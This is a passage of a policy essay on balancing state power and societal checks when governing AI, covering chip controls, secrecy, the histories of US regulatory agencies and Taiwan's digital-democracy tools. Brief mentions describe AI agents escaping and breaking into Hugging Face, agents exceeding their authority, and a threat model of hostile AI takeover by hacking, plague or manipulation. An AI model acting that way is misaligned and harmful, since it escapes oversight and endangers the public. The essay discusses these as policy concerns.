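How a government reaches the minimum level of state power can matter as much as how high that minimum is, because the tools it uses also affect society. If it reached the minimum by putting a freedom tag on everyone, organising could become so difficult that the simulation's shackled outcome disappeared. A country could then no longer meet the minimum and stay in the corridor.

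### Controls on laboratories and chips

Bostrom accepts that narrower measures can give partial protection. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a DNA synthesis machine. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous material. Anyone without that material or equipment could then be left alone. He warns that such measures cover only some scenarios and may not last.

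Frontier AI currently suits this approach because training the most capable models takes many specialised chips, and the data centres that house them are hard to hide. This makes it more like the real atomic bomb than the imaginary one made of glass and batteries.

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, says he would support a control on chips if legal liability rules proved too weak. Manufacturers would put a trusted component in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices, and the hardware would run only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies could not stop one company's chips and spare another's. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment.

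Buterin's rule is a clever answer to favouritism, since a government could not easily exempt its own army. It would also need far less knowledge about people than a freedom tag does. But it would not protect people from mistaken or extortionate use of the switch. Any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, which would give it great power over the hospitals and companies that had come to depend on AI.

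The effect would also fade. Buterin calls both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps" and expects a laptop to be able to do what a supercomputer could do five years before. Bullock and colleagues cite a similar trend, with computing needs halving every eight months. At that rate, better methods would make up for a 90 per cent cut in about 27 months and a 99 per cent cut in about 53 months. The real delay might be longer, since researchers also need computing power to find better methods. Even so, the minimum on the diagram would start low and rise as dangerous models needed less computing power, so society would have to grow stronger during the period of narrow controls.

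### Secrets

Narrow controls need less surveillance than a Panopticon, but they may still need secrecy. If inspectors find that a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, publishing their full report could help someone make one. Szilard had the same difficulty, because explaining the danger would also have spread it.

Secrecy then takes away the information outsiders need to judge the inspectors. Bostrom notes that critics might call a government dangerously unaccountable if it justifies harsh measures with secret information. He gives the example of a 1979 case in which the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that when a few experts can declare subjects off limits,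 the nuclear establishment can carry on as usual.

Secrecy can also hide mistakes from people who might have caught them. In 1954, American scientists expected a secret bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15 because they wrongly assumed one form of lithium would not add to the explosion. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

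An AI regulator could publish that a model failed a test, the deadline for fixing the problem and whether the company met it, while sharing the dangerous details only with independent scientists and a legislative committee. The public could then see whether the regulator acted, but not whether its decision was right. Society would lose power as a result, and the loss would be largest for the dangers that require the strongest state.

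### States that cause catastrophes

Strong states have themselves caused some of the worst disasters, though the horizontal line implies that more capacity is safer. Tens of millions of people starved in China during the Great Leap Forward, which the government had the power to impose and nobody outside it could stop. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union, which had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, blamed contaminated meat for years.

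Buterin applies this to AI. He quotes the freedom-tag scenario to show the appeal of central control, but replies that the centre is often the source of the risk. He thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI disaster, and that governments will by default exempt them, and the companies that work closely with them, from safety rules. Another of his examples, that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic, is weaker because the pandemic's origin remains disputed.

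Bostrom grants part of the point in his notes. He says strong surveillance might make leaders more or less prone to foolish decisions. He also imagines rulers who kill much of their own population because an AI police force can put down any revolt and robots can do the work. He thinks the same technology would weaken their motive, since they could hold power without killing anyone and there would be more wealth to share. This is true of a ruler who wants only security and wealth, but some rulers have killed for ideology or out of hatred.

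These cases suggest that the line should slope downward as society gets stronger. A state with high capacity and a weak society may be less safe than a slightly less capable state that journalists, scientists and courts can correct. The safe area would then lie towards the upper right of the diagram, and a country that moved straight up into despotism might not reach it. This weakens the case for accepting despotism in order to survive, but a free country still needs at least enough state capacity to stop a dangerous laboratory.

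### Making defence easier

If preventing catastrophe takes more state power than society can keep up with, another option is to reduce the power needed. In "My techno-optimism", a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Vitalik Buterin proposed d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Fortune, 2023). He argued that people should speed up the technologies that make defence easier than attack, and choose ones that do not give more power to a central authority.

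His 2025 essay imagines a pandemic in 2042. People carry air testers that a software update can adapt to a new virus, buildings filter their air, and hospitals can make a vaccine from open instructions. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask or stay home when their tester tells them to, which is enough to end the outbreak. The government does not have to find the person who released the virus. Buterin argues that a hostile AI would take over by hacking computers, creating a plague or manipulating people, so he recommends secure software, protection against disease and tools that help people judge information.

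In the example, moving the minimum from 0.8 to 0.6 lets the government act at once without leaving the corridor. Legal liability could help lower the minimum. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause catastrophic harm, which would give them a reason to secure it.

The idea of favouring protective technology is older than d/acc. Bostrom supports it under the name differential technological development, but he does not think it is enough where a defence is much harder to build than the weapon. A good air filter may stop a virus, but no comparable device stops a nuclear explosion. Bostrom and Buterin's main disagreement is probably about which of these AI resembles. Software flaws can be repaired, which favours the defender, but a hospital that updates its computers once a year may not benefit.

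Defence-first development also depends on people continuing to choose it. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people must keep building only technology that meets its criteria, and honouring others who do the same, long after its current supporters have died. The post grants that religions, markets and democracy have lasted this way, but says incentives often shape culture. Buterin proposes new ways of funding open projects, such as AI models that allocate money according to the judgements of human jurors. These might pay for air filters and secure software. They would do less to stop a company that could make more money from a dangerous product, so someone would still need the power to block the product.

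## Has regulatory power ever grown fast and stayed constrained?

Congress and presidents gave federal agencies large new powers several times in the twentieth century, over drugs, business, atomic energy and spying. For example, no company may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Outsiders eventually found ways to check these agencies, but some of the checks took decades. If AI keeps changing quickly, how long checks take could matter as much as whether they arrive.

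### Drug regulation, 1906 to 1962

The FDA began as the Bureau of Chemistry, an office in the Department of Agriculture. After journalists exposed filthy meatpacking plants and fraudulent medicines, Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a critical history of the agency published by Reason, notes that the bureau's budget rose from $155,000 in 1906 to nearly $1 million in 1908 but that its legal powers were limited. Officials could act against mislabelled or contaminated products but could not stop a company from launching a drug. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure.

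In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. The FDA could seize the stock only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. If the FDA raised no objection within a set period, usually 60 days, the company could go ahead.

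By 1960 the FDA had only seven full-time doctors reviewing new drugs. One of them, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more evidence about a sedative called thalidomide, which turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. A senator's drug bill had been stuck in Congress until a newspaper reported her story. The 1962 law that followed made companies prove that a drug worked, required the FDA's explicit approval and gave the agency control over clinical trials.

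In *Reputation and Power*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA drew its power mainly from its reputation for competence and vigilance, and that this reputation also limited what it could do. According to *Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, he holds that people judge an agency by whether it gets decisions right, has the skill to do so, follows proper procedure and treats those affected with compassion. A good reputation then supports three kinds of power: ordering companies to do things, keeping products off the market, and shaping the concepts everyone else uses, such as what counts as proof that a drug works.

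The magazine Asterisk lists the audiences the FDA depended on, including the public, Congress, the drug industry and scientists, any of which could support or challenge the agency. This list describes societal power in more detail than the single score on Acemoglu and Robinson's diagram. It also suggests that reputation is a flawed check. The public sees the children harmed by a bad drug but rarely sees the patients who died waiting for a good one, so an agency that protects its reputation may become too cautious.

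Companies had a check on the FDA almost at once, because the 1938 law let them appeal to a federal court if the agency refused a drug. Patients waited much longer for one. In October 1988 AIDS activists besieged the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments, and in 1992 the FDA created a quicker route for drugs against serious diseases.

The drug case is therefore a better example of constrained power than of fast growth. The agency took 56 years to go from checking labels to controlling the whole market, and each large step followed a disaster or a near-disaster.

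### The New Deal agencies

Federal power over business grew much faster in the 1930s. By early 1933 about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, and Congress gave President Franklin Roosevelt's administration authority over wages, prices, farm output, the stock market and labour disputes. Federal civilian employment rose from about 600,000 in 1933 to about 950,000 in 1939. Many of the new agencies wrote rules, investigated companies for breaking them and judged the cases themselves.

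The Supreme Court imposed the first check in May 1935, when it unanimously struck down the law behind the National Recovery Administration's industry codes. Congress had passed the law less than two years earlier, and the agency had already approved more than 500 codes. But from 1937 the Court upheld most New Deal laws, so critics had to look for other ways to control the agencies.

Lawyers led the search for ways to constrain the agencies. According to Dudley (2022), the American Bar Association supported legislation for an administrative court that would oversee the agencies, especially those it disliked, such as the National Labor Relations Board. The lawyers' motives were mixed, since many of them represented companies that the agencies regulated. In 1940 Congress passed a bill to restrict the agencies, but Roosevelt vetoed it. A committee appointed by his attorney general had also studied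 how the agencies worked, and its 1941 report supplied much of the material for a milder law.

President Truman signed the Administrative Procedure Act in June 1946. It requires agencies to publish most proposed rules and consider public comments on them. In formal cases, it separates the officials who investigate and prosecute from those who decide. Courts can overturn a decision that is arbitrary or goes beyond the agency's legal powers. The publication and comment requirements do not apply to military or foreign affairs, an exemption a government could use for much of its work on AI.

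Historians and lawyers disagree about why the constraint came when it did:

- Dudley follows the legal scholar George Shepherd in calling the act a "fierce compromise" between expert administration and accountability to the legislature.
- *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (1999) argues that New Deal Democrats expected to lose power in the late 1940s and wanted to "hard wire" their policies. Slow procedures and court review would make it harder for Republicans to undo them.
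- Kovacs, in *Avoiding Authoritarianism in the Administrative Procedure Act*, stresses the fear that the United States might follow the dictatorships then rising abroad.
- Rabkin (2023) objects to treating the act as a settlement between friends and enemies of the New Deal, because this leaves out other problems that the attorney general's committee thought deserved reform.

If the hard-wiring account is right, a government may accept limits on its agencies because it expects its opponents to run them next. A good time to push for a constrained AI regulator would then be shortly before an election that the party in power expects to lose. The motive is much weaker in countries where rulers do not expect to lose power.

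The 13-year wait also had a benefit. The bill Roosevelt vetoed would probably have tied up agencies that were still learning their work, while the 1946 act rested on years of study. The 1946 act did not stop the agencies from growing. *The Legislative History of the Administrative Procedure Act* (Elias, 2015) describes their power as expanding at an accelerated pace both during the New Deal and after the Second World War. The state gained capacity and accepted new checks in the same period, as the Red Queen effect would lead one to expect, but this does not prove that either caused the other.

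### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1946 Congress gave control of a new and dangerous technology to one body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the bomb factories and laboratories the army had built during the war. The government owned all the reactors, the AEC controlled the technical information, and its staff were exempt from civil service rules (Buck, 1983, *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*). A joint committee of Congress and a panel of outside scientists watched over it, mostly in secret.

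In 1954 Congress opened atomic energy to private companies, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would get ahead in civilian reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission now had to build weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from it. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that these duties proved incompatible within a single agency.

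The conflict appeared within two years. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's advisory committee of reactor experts found too little evidence that it could operate there without danger to the public. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking, although the commissioners had not yet decided on the permit. A dissenting commissioner revealed the experts' conclusion to Congress, but the AEC refused to give the report to Michigan's governor. It then approved construction by three votes to one, on the condition that the group resolve the safety questions before operating the reactor.

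Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the joint committee, responded with three reforms that made the expert committee permanent by law, made its reports on licences public and required public hearings on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three, but Anderson attached them to a bill it badly wanted, which provided $500 million of government accident insurance on top of the $60 million available from private insurers. The bill passed in 1957, about a year after the dispute.

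Anderson's staff also considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. The same argument could come up in any country with few people able to examine a frontier AI model. The delay weakened nuclear regulation. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's caseload of licences and inspections grew by about 600 per cent while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent, so each person had nearly five times as much to do. Spending by the whole agency stayed at roughly $2.3 billion to $2.5 billion a year, according to Buck. The AEC meanwhile diverted money from safety research on existing reactors to a new design it was promoting.

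The best evidence that promotion distorted regulation comes from how the AEC handled tests in late 1970 and early 1971. Engineers drained a simulated reactor core through a break and then injected emergency cooling water. About 90 per cent of the water escaped through the same break before reaching the core. The simulated core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep it quiet, even from the joint committee, while it rushed out interim rules. When the news emerged, critics forced hearings that lasted 135 days and exposed disagreements among the AEC's own experts.

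The AEC suffered more damage in July 1971, when environmentalists won a lawsuit over a plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. A new law required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions, and the AEC had interpreted it narrowly to avoid delays. A month after the ruling, the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, and his colleagues decided not to appeal. In October he told industry leaders not to expect the agency to fight their political battles.

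By the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) own account, both supporters and critics of nuclear power came to want regulation separated from promotion. The industry wanted faster licences, especially after the 1973 oil embargo, and critics wanted a regulator they could trust. A U.S. Senate committee described the bill that became the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* as a way to combine scattered energy research and strengthen nuclear regulation. President Ford signed it in October 1974, and the NRC opened the following January. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) reports that both the NRC and the Department of Energy, which took over the promotional work in 1977, survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

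Separating the two jobs constrained one part of the state and strengthened another. The new regulator still listened to the industry, but officials whose job was to promote reactors could no longer overrule it. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the regulator stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. This is closer to a Shackled Leviathan than anything else in the American record on a potentially catastrophic technology, but it applied only to civilian reactors, since nuclear weapons stayed with the department that made them.

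### The intelligence agencies

The Cold War also produced agencies whose growth few outsiders could see. Congress created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947, and in 1952 Truman secretly ordered the creation of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The CIA's covert-action office grew from 302 people in 1949 to 2,812 in 1952, plus 3,142 contract staff overseas, and its annual budget rose from under $5 million to $82 million. A few senior members of Congress heard about such matters, but many of them preferred not to ask about them.

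Constraint began in March 1971, when activists stole files from a small FBI office in Pennsylvania and posted them to newspapers. The files led to the exposure of COINTELPRO, a programme begun in 1956 to disrupt political groups. In December 1974 the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The next month the Senate set up an inquiry under Senator Frank Church.

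The Church Committee found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters between 1953 and 1973. Telegraph companies had given the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams for 30 years. The FBI had tried to break up Martin Luther King's marriage and had sent him an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself. Congress then created permanent intelligence committees. In 1978 it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required the government to get a warrant from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States to collect foreign intelligence.

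The new rules changed behaviour for a time. FBI domestic security investigations fell from more than 21,000 in 1973 to about 600 in late 1976, after the attorney general issued stricter guidelines. But the special court met in secret and normally heard only the government's side. From 1979 to 2012 it received nearly 34,000 applications and rejected 11. Its defenders reply that judges often made the government change an application before approving it. In 2013 the presiding judge said they had recently required substantial changes to about a quarter of applications.

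In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a secret order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that required a telephone company to hand over, every day, the records of all its customers' calls. The programme had started after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the court had approved it since 2006. A federal oversight board could not identify a case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

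Four months before Snowden's disclosure, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a related surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had listened to them. Secrecy had kept the courts from deciding whether the law was constitutional. An AI agency that could classify its test results might be equally hard to sue.

### Higgs's ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist and historian Robert Higgs gives a less hopeful account of the same century. In a war or a depression, the public demands action and the government takes new powers, often by issuing orders, whose costs are less visible than taxes. When the crisis ends, officials and the groups that benefit from the new powers defend them, and voters have grown used to them. The government shrinks only part of the way back, so the next crisis starts from a higher level. Higgs calls this the ratchet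 effect.

The Second World War fits his argument well. US federal civilian employment rose from about 1 million in 1940 to 3.8 million in 1945, and was still about 1.9 million in 1950. The number of Americans paying income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945, and it has remained a mass tax. The response to 11 September also fits, since Congress ended one phone surveillance programme in 2015 but kept most of the surveillance powers it had granted since 2001.

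Governments do give up some powers, however. Congress let the Civil War income tax lapse in 1872, a case that a history focused on the twentieth century leaves out. Wartime price controls ended soon after 1945. Federal spending rose from just under 10 per cent of national income in 1940 to more than 40 per cent during the war, then fell below 12 per cent by 1948. Governments also grow without a crisis. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built a larger state than the United States did.

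How much the U.S. federal government grew in later years depends on the measure. The Federal Register, which publishes federal rules and notices, grew from about 9,500 pages in 1950 to more than 90,000 in 2024. Over the same period, federal civilian employment rose from 1.9 million to 3 million but fell relative to the population. Because the government relies heavily on contractors, its employee count understates its reach.

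The ratchet is consistent with the corridor theory. Higgs asks how much power a government keeps after a crisis, while Acemoglu and Robinson ask whether anyone can check that power. Most of the powers in these episodes survived, as Higgs would predict, but so did most of the constraints. Agencies still follow the 1946 act, and the intelligence committees still exist. Yet a crisis can loosen constraints that society has already won. After 2001, the government bypassed the 1978 law, and Congress later widened what the law allowed.

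### How long constraint took

The lag is the time between an agency gaining a power and outsiders gaining a dependable way to check it. Choosing the dates takes some judgement, so the table gives both an early, partial check and a fuller one.

| Power and starting date | Early check | Lag in years | Fuller constraint | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval, 1938 | Companies' right of appeal, 1938 | 0 | Faster access for patients, 1992 | 54 |
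| New Deal agencies, 1933 | Court strikes down industry codes, 1935 | 2 | Administrative Procedure Act, 1946 | 13 |
| Licensing of civilian reactors, 1954 | Public hearings and safety reports, 1957 | 3 | Separate regulator, 1974 | 20 |
| Cold War intelligence, 1947 | Court requires warrants for domestic security wiretaps, 1972 | 25 | Surveillance law, 1978 | 31 |
| Bulk phone records, 2001 | Secret court's approval, 2006 | 5 | Congress ends bulk collection, 2015 | 14 |

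Checks came soonest where organised companies could see what an agency was doing to them and had lawyers to fight it. The public waited longest, and secrecy lengthened the wait. The lag in the table's atomic row would be 28 years if it started in 1946, when the AEC gained its monopoly.

Delays like these could matter more for AI, because the computing power needed for a given level of performance is falling quickly. If it kept halving every eight months, it would halve 19 times in the 13 years it took to constrain the New Deal agencies. The trend is unlikely to hold that long, but even in the year between the Lake Erie dispute and Anderson's reforms, the requirement would fall by about two-thirds. A law that set a computing threshold for inspection could be out of date before the first court case about it finished.

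### What made constraint possible

Scandals contributed to almost every episode. The poisoning of patients led Congress to give the FDA more power, while the discovery that other agencies had hidden test results and opened letters led it to restrain them. AI has already had scandals about the technology, such as the escaped agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and these tend to lead to new regulatory powers. A scandal that constrains an AI regulator would have to be about the regulator itself, and it may not come until officials have misused their powers for years.

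Someone also has to disclose the facts. A commissioner disclosed the reactor experts' warning, burglars exposed COINTELPRO and a contractor leaked the court order, which allowed reporters to publish what they had learned. The press covers AI actively, and California protects employees of frontier developers who raise concerns. Government staff who test models under secrecy rules would need similar protection and a safe way to report to a legislature, because the developer's employees may not know what the agency does with the results.

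Organised professions helped the critics persist. The bar association campaigned for years, and outside scientists could tell Congress that the AEC's cooling rules were inadequate. AI researchers have no comparable body that licenses members or speaks for them, and many of the best-informed researchers work for AI companies or hope to. Independent scientists advise the EU's AI Office, and some non-profit groups test models, but both depend largely on others to give them access.

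Courts constrained regulators when they had a law to apply and a plaintiff who could prove an injury. The Calvert Cliffs ruling came only 19 months after the environmental law took effect. The White House accord on AI gives judges almost no comparable law to apply, and the EU's rules make it easier for companies to challenge fines than for the public to challenge inaction. A legislature could fix much of this by giving outside groups an explicit right to sue a regulator that ignores its duties.

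State governments can act as rivals to federal regulators on AI too, but the nuclear case shows how easily they can lose that power. In 1969 Minnesota limited a plant's radioactive releases to about 3 per cent of what the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) allowed. The federal courts later ruled that only the federal government could set such limits. By then the dispute had helped put pressure on the AEC, which in 1971 proposed to cut permissible releases by a factor of about 100. If Congress overrides state AI laws, the states could lose the power to apply such pressure before they have used it much.

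### What four American cases cannot show

These episodes all come from the United States, a rich democracy that was already in the corridor, with elections, independent courts and private newspapers. The Depression that brought the New Deal also helped bring Hitler to power in Germany. His government suspended civil liberties in February 1933 by an emergency decree, which stayed in force until the regime fell in 1945. The difference supports Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that the effect of a crisis depends on the prior balance between state and society, but two countries are too few to show how strong society has to be to keep a growing state constrained.

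Other American cases would also look worse. In 1942 the government began removing about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, from their homes, and the Supreme Court upheld the removal in 1944. In 1988 Congress apologised and approved compensation for survivors. Courts and newspapers gave little protection to a small group that most of the public feared.

The cases are also in the table because historians have documented them well, which usually means that someone opened the files. An agency that kept its abuses secret would be missing from the table, and its lag would be longer than any listed. The average lag in the table is therefore probably shorter than the true average, even for the United States.

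Finally, most of these agencies could make a serious mistake and continue their work. At Three Mile Island, about half the reactor core melted, but the containment building held. Afterward, the NRC tightened operator training, expanded its inspections and studied the small failures it had overlooked. No agency in the record had to get both its constraints and its competence right before an accident that nobody could recover from.

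## What does Taiwan show about state and society building technical skill together?

In the American cases, people outside government often gained a check on an agency years after it gained its powers. Taiwan may offer a quicker route, because volunteers there learned to build public technology at about the same time as ministries did. Weyl and Tang argue that technology is squeezing the corridor from both sides, but they use Taiwan as evidence that it can also strengthen democracy. Tang helped build much of what they describe, so their account needs checking against independent studies.

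### From an occupied parliament to a ministry

g0v, pronounced "gov zero", is a network of volunteers who build software for public use. It began in 2012, when civic hackers including Kao Chia-liang copied data from government websites and published it more clearly at the same addresses, with the "o" in "gov" changed to a zero. Kramer, in *How Taiwan is leading the way in digital democracy*, quotes Weyl and Tang's account that some copies became more popular than the originals and that ministers began to adopt their designs.

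In March 2014 students and activists occupied Taiwan's parliament for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China that the governing party was rushing through. g0v volunteers broadcast the protest online. The agreement never took effect, and the premier resigned by the end of the year, as Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* recounts. A minister, Jaclyn Tsai, then went to a g0v hackathon to ask for help consulting the public, and volunteers turned her prototype into vTaiwan.

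A vTaiwan consultation started online. Officials and scholars then answered the main points at a public meeting, which was followed by a smaller meeting of the people affected. The government was supposed to act on the points of agreement or explain why it could not. The first topic, a law for closely held companies, took about three months in 2015, and only about 20 people contributed face to face.

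The government also built its own platform, Join, for petitions on almost any subject. If 5,000 people sign a petition, the responsible ministry has to answer. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation* describes how a petition for easier access to menstrual products gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks and won the authorities' approval in March 2017.

Audrey Tang, a programmer and g0v contributor, joined the cabinet in 2016 as the minister responsible for digital policy. Tang's office trained "participation officers", civil servants who handle public consultations inside their own ministries. Tang became the first head of the Ministry of Digital Affairs in 2022 and left in 2024.

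### How Polis finds agreement

The online stage of vTaiwan uses Polis, an open-source program developed in the United States. The organiser, called the convener, writes some short statements to start. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add their own statements but cannot reply to anyone else's, which limits trolling but also prevents people from answering objections directly.

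The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Principal component analysis compresses this table into a two-dimensional map by finding the directions along which people's votes differ most. A clustering method then groups people who are close together on the map.

To find agreement across groups, Polis estimates the probability that a member of each group will agree with a statement:

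(number in the group who agreed + 1) / (number in the group who saw it + 2)

It then multiplies these probabilities together. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls the result group-informed consensus. In the invented example below, all 900 people in one group and all 100 in the other vote.

| Statement | Large group agreeing | Small group agreeing | Everyone agreeing | Polis score |
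|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the company | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.18 |
| Make drivers buy insurance | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

Polis ranks insurance above the ban, which would come first in an ordinary poll, because even a large group's support cannot make up for another group's opposition.

The result depends on how the software draws the groups. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations with complete voting records. The program sorts participants into two to five groups, so it cannot show the public as a single group with a range of views. It reported two groups in about three-quarters of the conversations. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes, using the program's limits, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upwards, though he doesn't claim that his numbers are more correct.

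Polis also selects which statements people see. For most of the time since 2018, it has given more weight to statements that earlier voters agreed with. A statement supported by all of its first ten voters gets 121 times the weight of an otherwise identical one opposed by all of its first ten. The convener can also reject a statement without notifying its author.

Some people may also end up in a group that represents them badly. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that the clustering method can assign someone to a group whose centre is far from their views, and discusses fairer methods. Gelauff cites a randomised trial in which participants felt better represented by a summary based on voting theory than by Polis's summary.

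### The Uber consultation

Uber arrived in Taiwan in 2013 and registered as a software company, although the government thought it was running an unlicensed taxi service. vTaiwan took up the dispute in July 2015. Moats and Tseng report in *Sorting a Public* that 1,737 people cast 47,539 votes on 196 statements, or about 27 votes per person.

Moats and Tseng followed the consultation day by day. Polis sorted participants into four groups on the first day, three on the second and two on the third, with the final two broadly for and against Uber. They argue that Polis and the organisers helped produce this division. The opening question was a yes-or-no question about whether UberX had to obey the same laws as taxis, while many of the statements proposed something in between and drew support from both groups. The moderator also deleted long or repetitive statements and reworded some others.

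They acknowledge a weakness in their own maps, which show only votes in favour. Two groups that like some of the same statements may still be sharply divided over what they reject. The 2015 consultation took place before Polis began to favour popular statements, so that feature cannot explain the agreement reached there.

vTaiwan's discussion of Uber produced plenty of agreement, according to Tang's own 2016 account, parts of which Nishio translates in *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*. At first one group, with 45 per cent of participants, wanted the city of Taipei to cancel Uber's registration. By the end, 95 per cent of participants across both groups thought the government should use the dispute to push taxis to match Uber's quality. A statement that citizens had no need to give their opinion received more votes against it than any other statement.

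At a public meeting that August, Uber accepted the main points of agreement, and the government promised to turn them into regulations. In October 2016, new rules put one of those points into effect by letting licensed taxis that took bookings through an app go without the usual yellow paint. Moats and Tseng credit the consultation with several such changes.

But Uber kept running its unlicensed service. In December 2016 a commentator in the Taipei Times (2016) was still urging the transport ministry to create a legal category for companies like it. Parliament then raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger transport to NT$25 million, about US$800,000. Uber suspended its service in February 2017 and returned in April with licensed car-rental firms. A 2019 rule barred most of that arrangement, and Uber switched to working with licensed taxis.

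City Monitor describes the outcome as a "capitulation" by Uber to public consensus, but the fines probably deserve more of the credit. The consultation helped the government write rules that both sides could accept. Uber did not follow them until more than four years after the first vote, and making it do so required the power to punish a foreign company. The state needed both consultation and enforcement, which fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory better than the idea that consultation alone settled the dispute.

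### Assemblies on AI and fraud

Anyone with the link could join the Uber consultation, so its participants were not a random sample of the public. In March 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs tried random selection. It sent text messages to 200,000 phone numbers and chose about 450 volunteers who, as a group, matched the population on characteristics such as age and region. They met online for a day in groups of about ten to discuss how to deal with AI-generated fraud and false information, especially advertisements in which faked celebrities recommended investments.

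In an interview in *Democratization*, Tang (2026) says that the government published draft laws that May and that parliament passed them in July. The main one, an anti-fraud act, requires large platforms to verify who is paying for an advertisement and can make them share liability for victims' losses. The response was fast, and the assembly's sample was much better than an open website would have provided. But Tang does not say which clauses came from the assembly, and ministries were already under heavy pressure to act on fraud.

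Tang's claim that Taiwan now has "just no deepfake ads anymore on social media" is too strong. In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million because some Facebook advertisements did not fully disclose who was behind them. *AI應用兒少、人權與性別影響評估 專家示警深偽風險高* (2026), from Taiwan's Central News Agency, reports that experts ranked deepfakes among the top three risks in each of three official assessments of AI's effects on children, human rights and gender. Those assessments cover sexual images and other abuses as well as advertisements, so Tang may still be right that the law greatly reduced one kind of fraud.

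Labelling AI content has been slower. According to UA.News' *Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs promotes three-tier AI content labeling*, the ministry spent a year discussing labels with Meta, Google and the messaging company Line. The ministry wants creators to disclose AI content, platforms to label what creators miss, and the public to be able to report the rest.

vTaiwan's volunteers have held their own consultation on regulating AI. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) studied it and reports that Polis found five opinion groups, the most it can report. The online votes then guided a workshop in person. AI regulation may divide people in more ways than Uber did, or the program may have had more statements on which to separate them.

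### A law that binds ministries

In July 2023 Taiwan's vice premier expected a draft AI law to be ready that September, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. The government published a draft in July 2024, and parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act in December 2025, which took effect on 14 January 2026. The act has only 20 clauses, according to Stanford FSI's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*, and sets out seven principles, including human autonomy, safety and accountability.

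The act places no duties on private companies. Li and Hsiung, in *AI Watch*, explain that the National Science and Technology Council is the lead authority, while regulators in health, finance, transport and other fields keep control of AI there. These regulators can punish misuse of AI only under other laws. A cabinet committee announced in May 2026 coordinates them.

On 7 July 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs published a framework for these regulators to use in judging risks. UDN's *數發部公告AI風險分類框架 助各部會識別評估與應對* lists its 20 types of risk, which include dangerous capabilities, AI agents that exceed their authority, and the concentration of power. A regulator first lists the uses of AI in its industry and identifies the risks, then decides how serious they are and what to do. It can ask for information, require approval in advance, or restrict or ban a use where the law allows. Tseng notes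 in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework* that the framework binds agencies, and that companies will have to follow only the rules that agencies later base on it.

UDN's *「AI 風險分類」線上檢核系統 數發部攜手八大部會年底完成* reports a deputy minister's timetable. Eight ministries are to finish their assessments by the end of 2026, all agencies are to review their laws by June 2027, and new rules are due by January 2028. High-risk uses will need at least disclosure, a way to compensate victims, and insurance.

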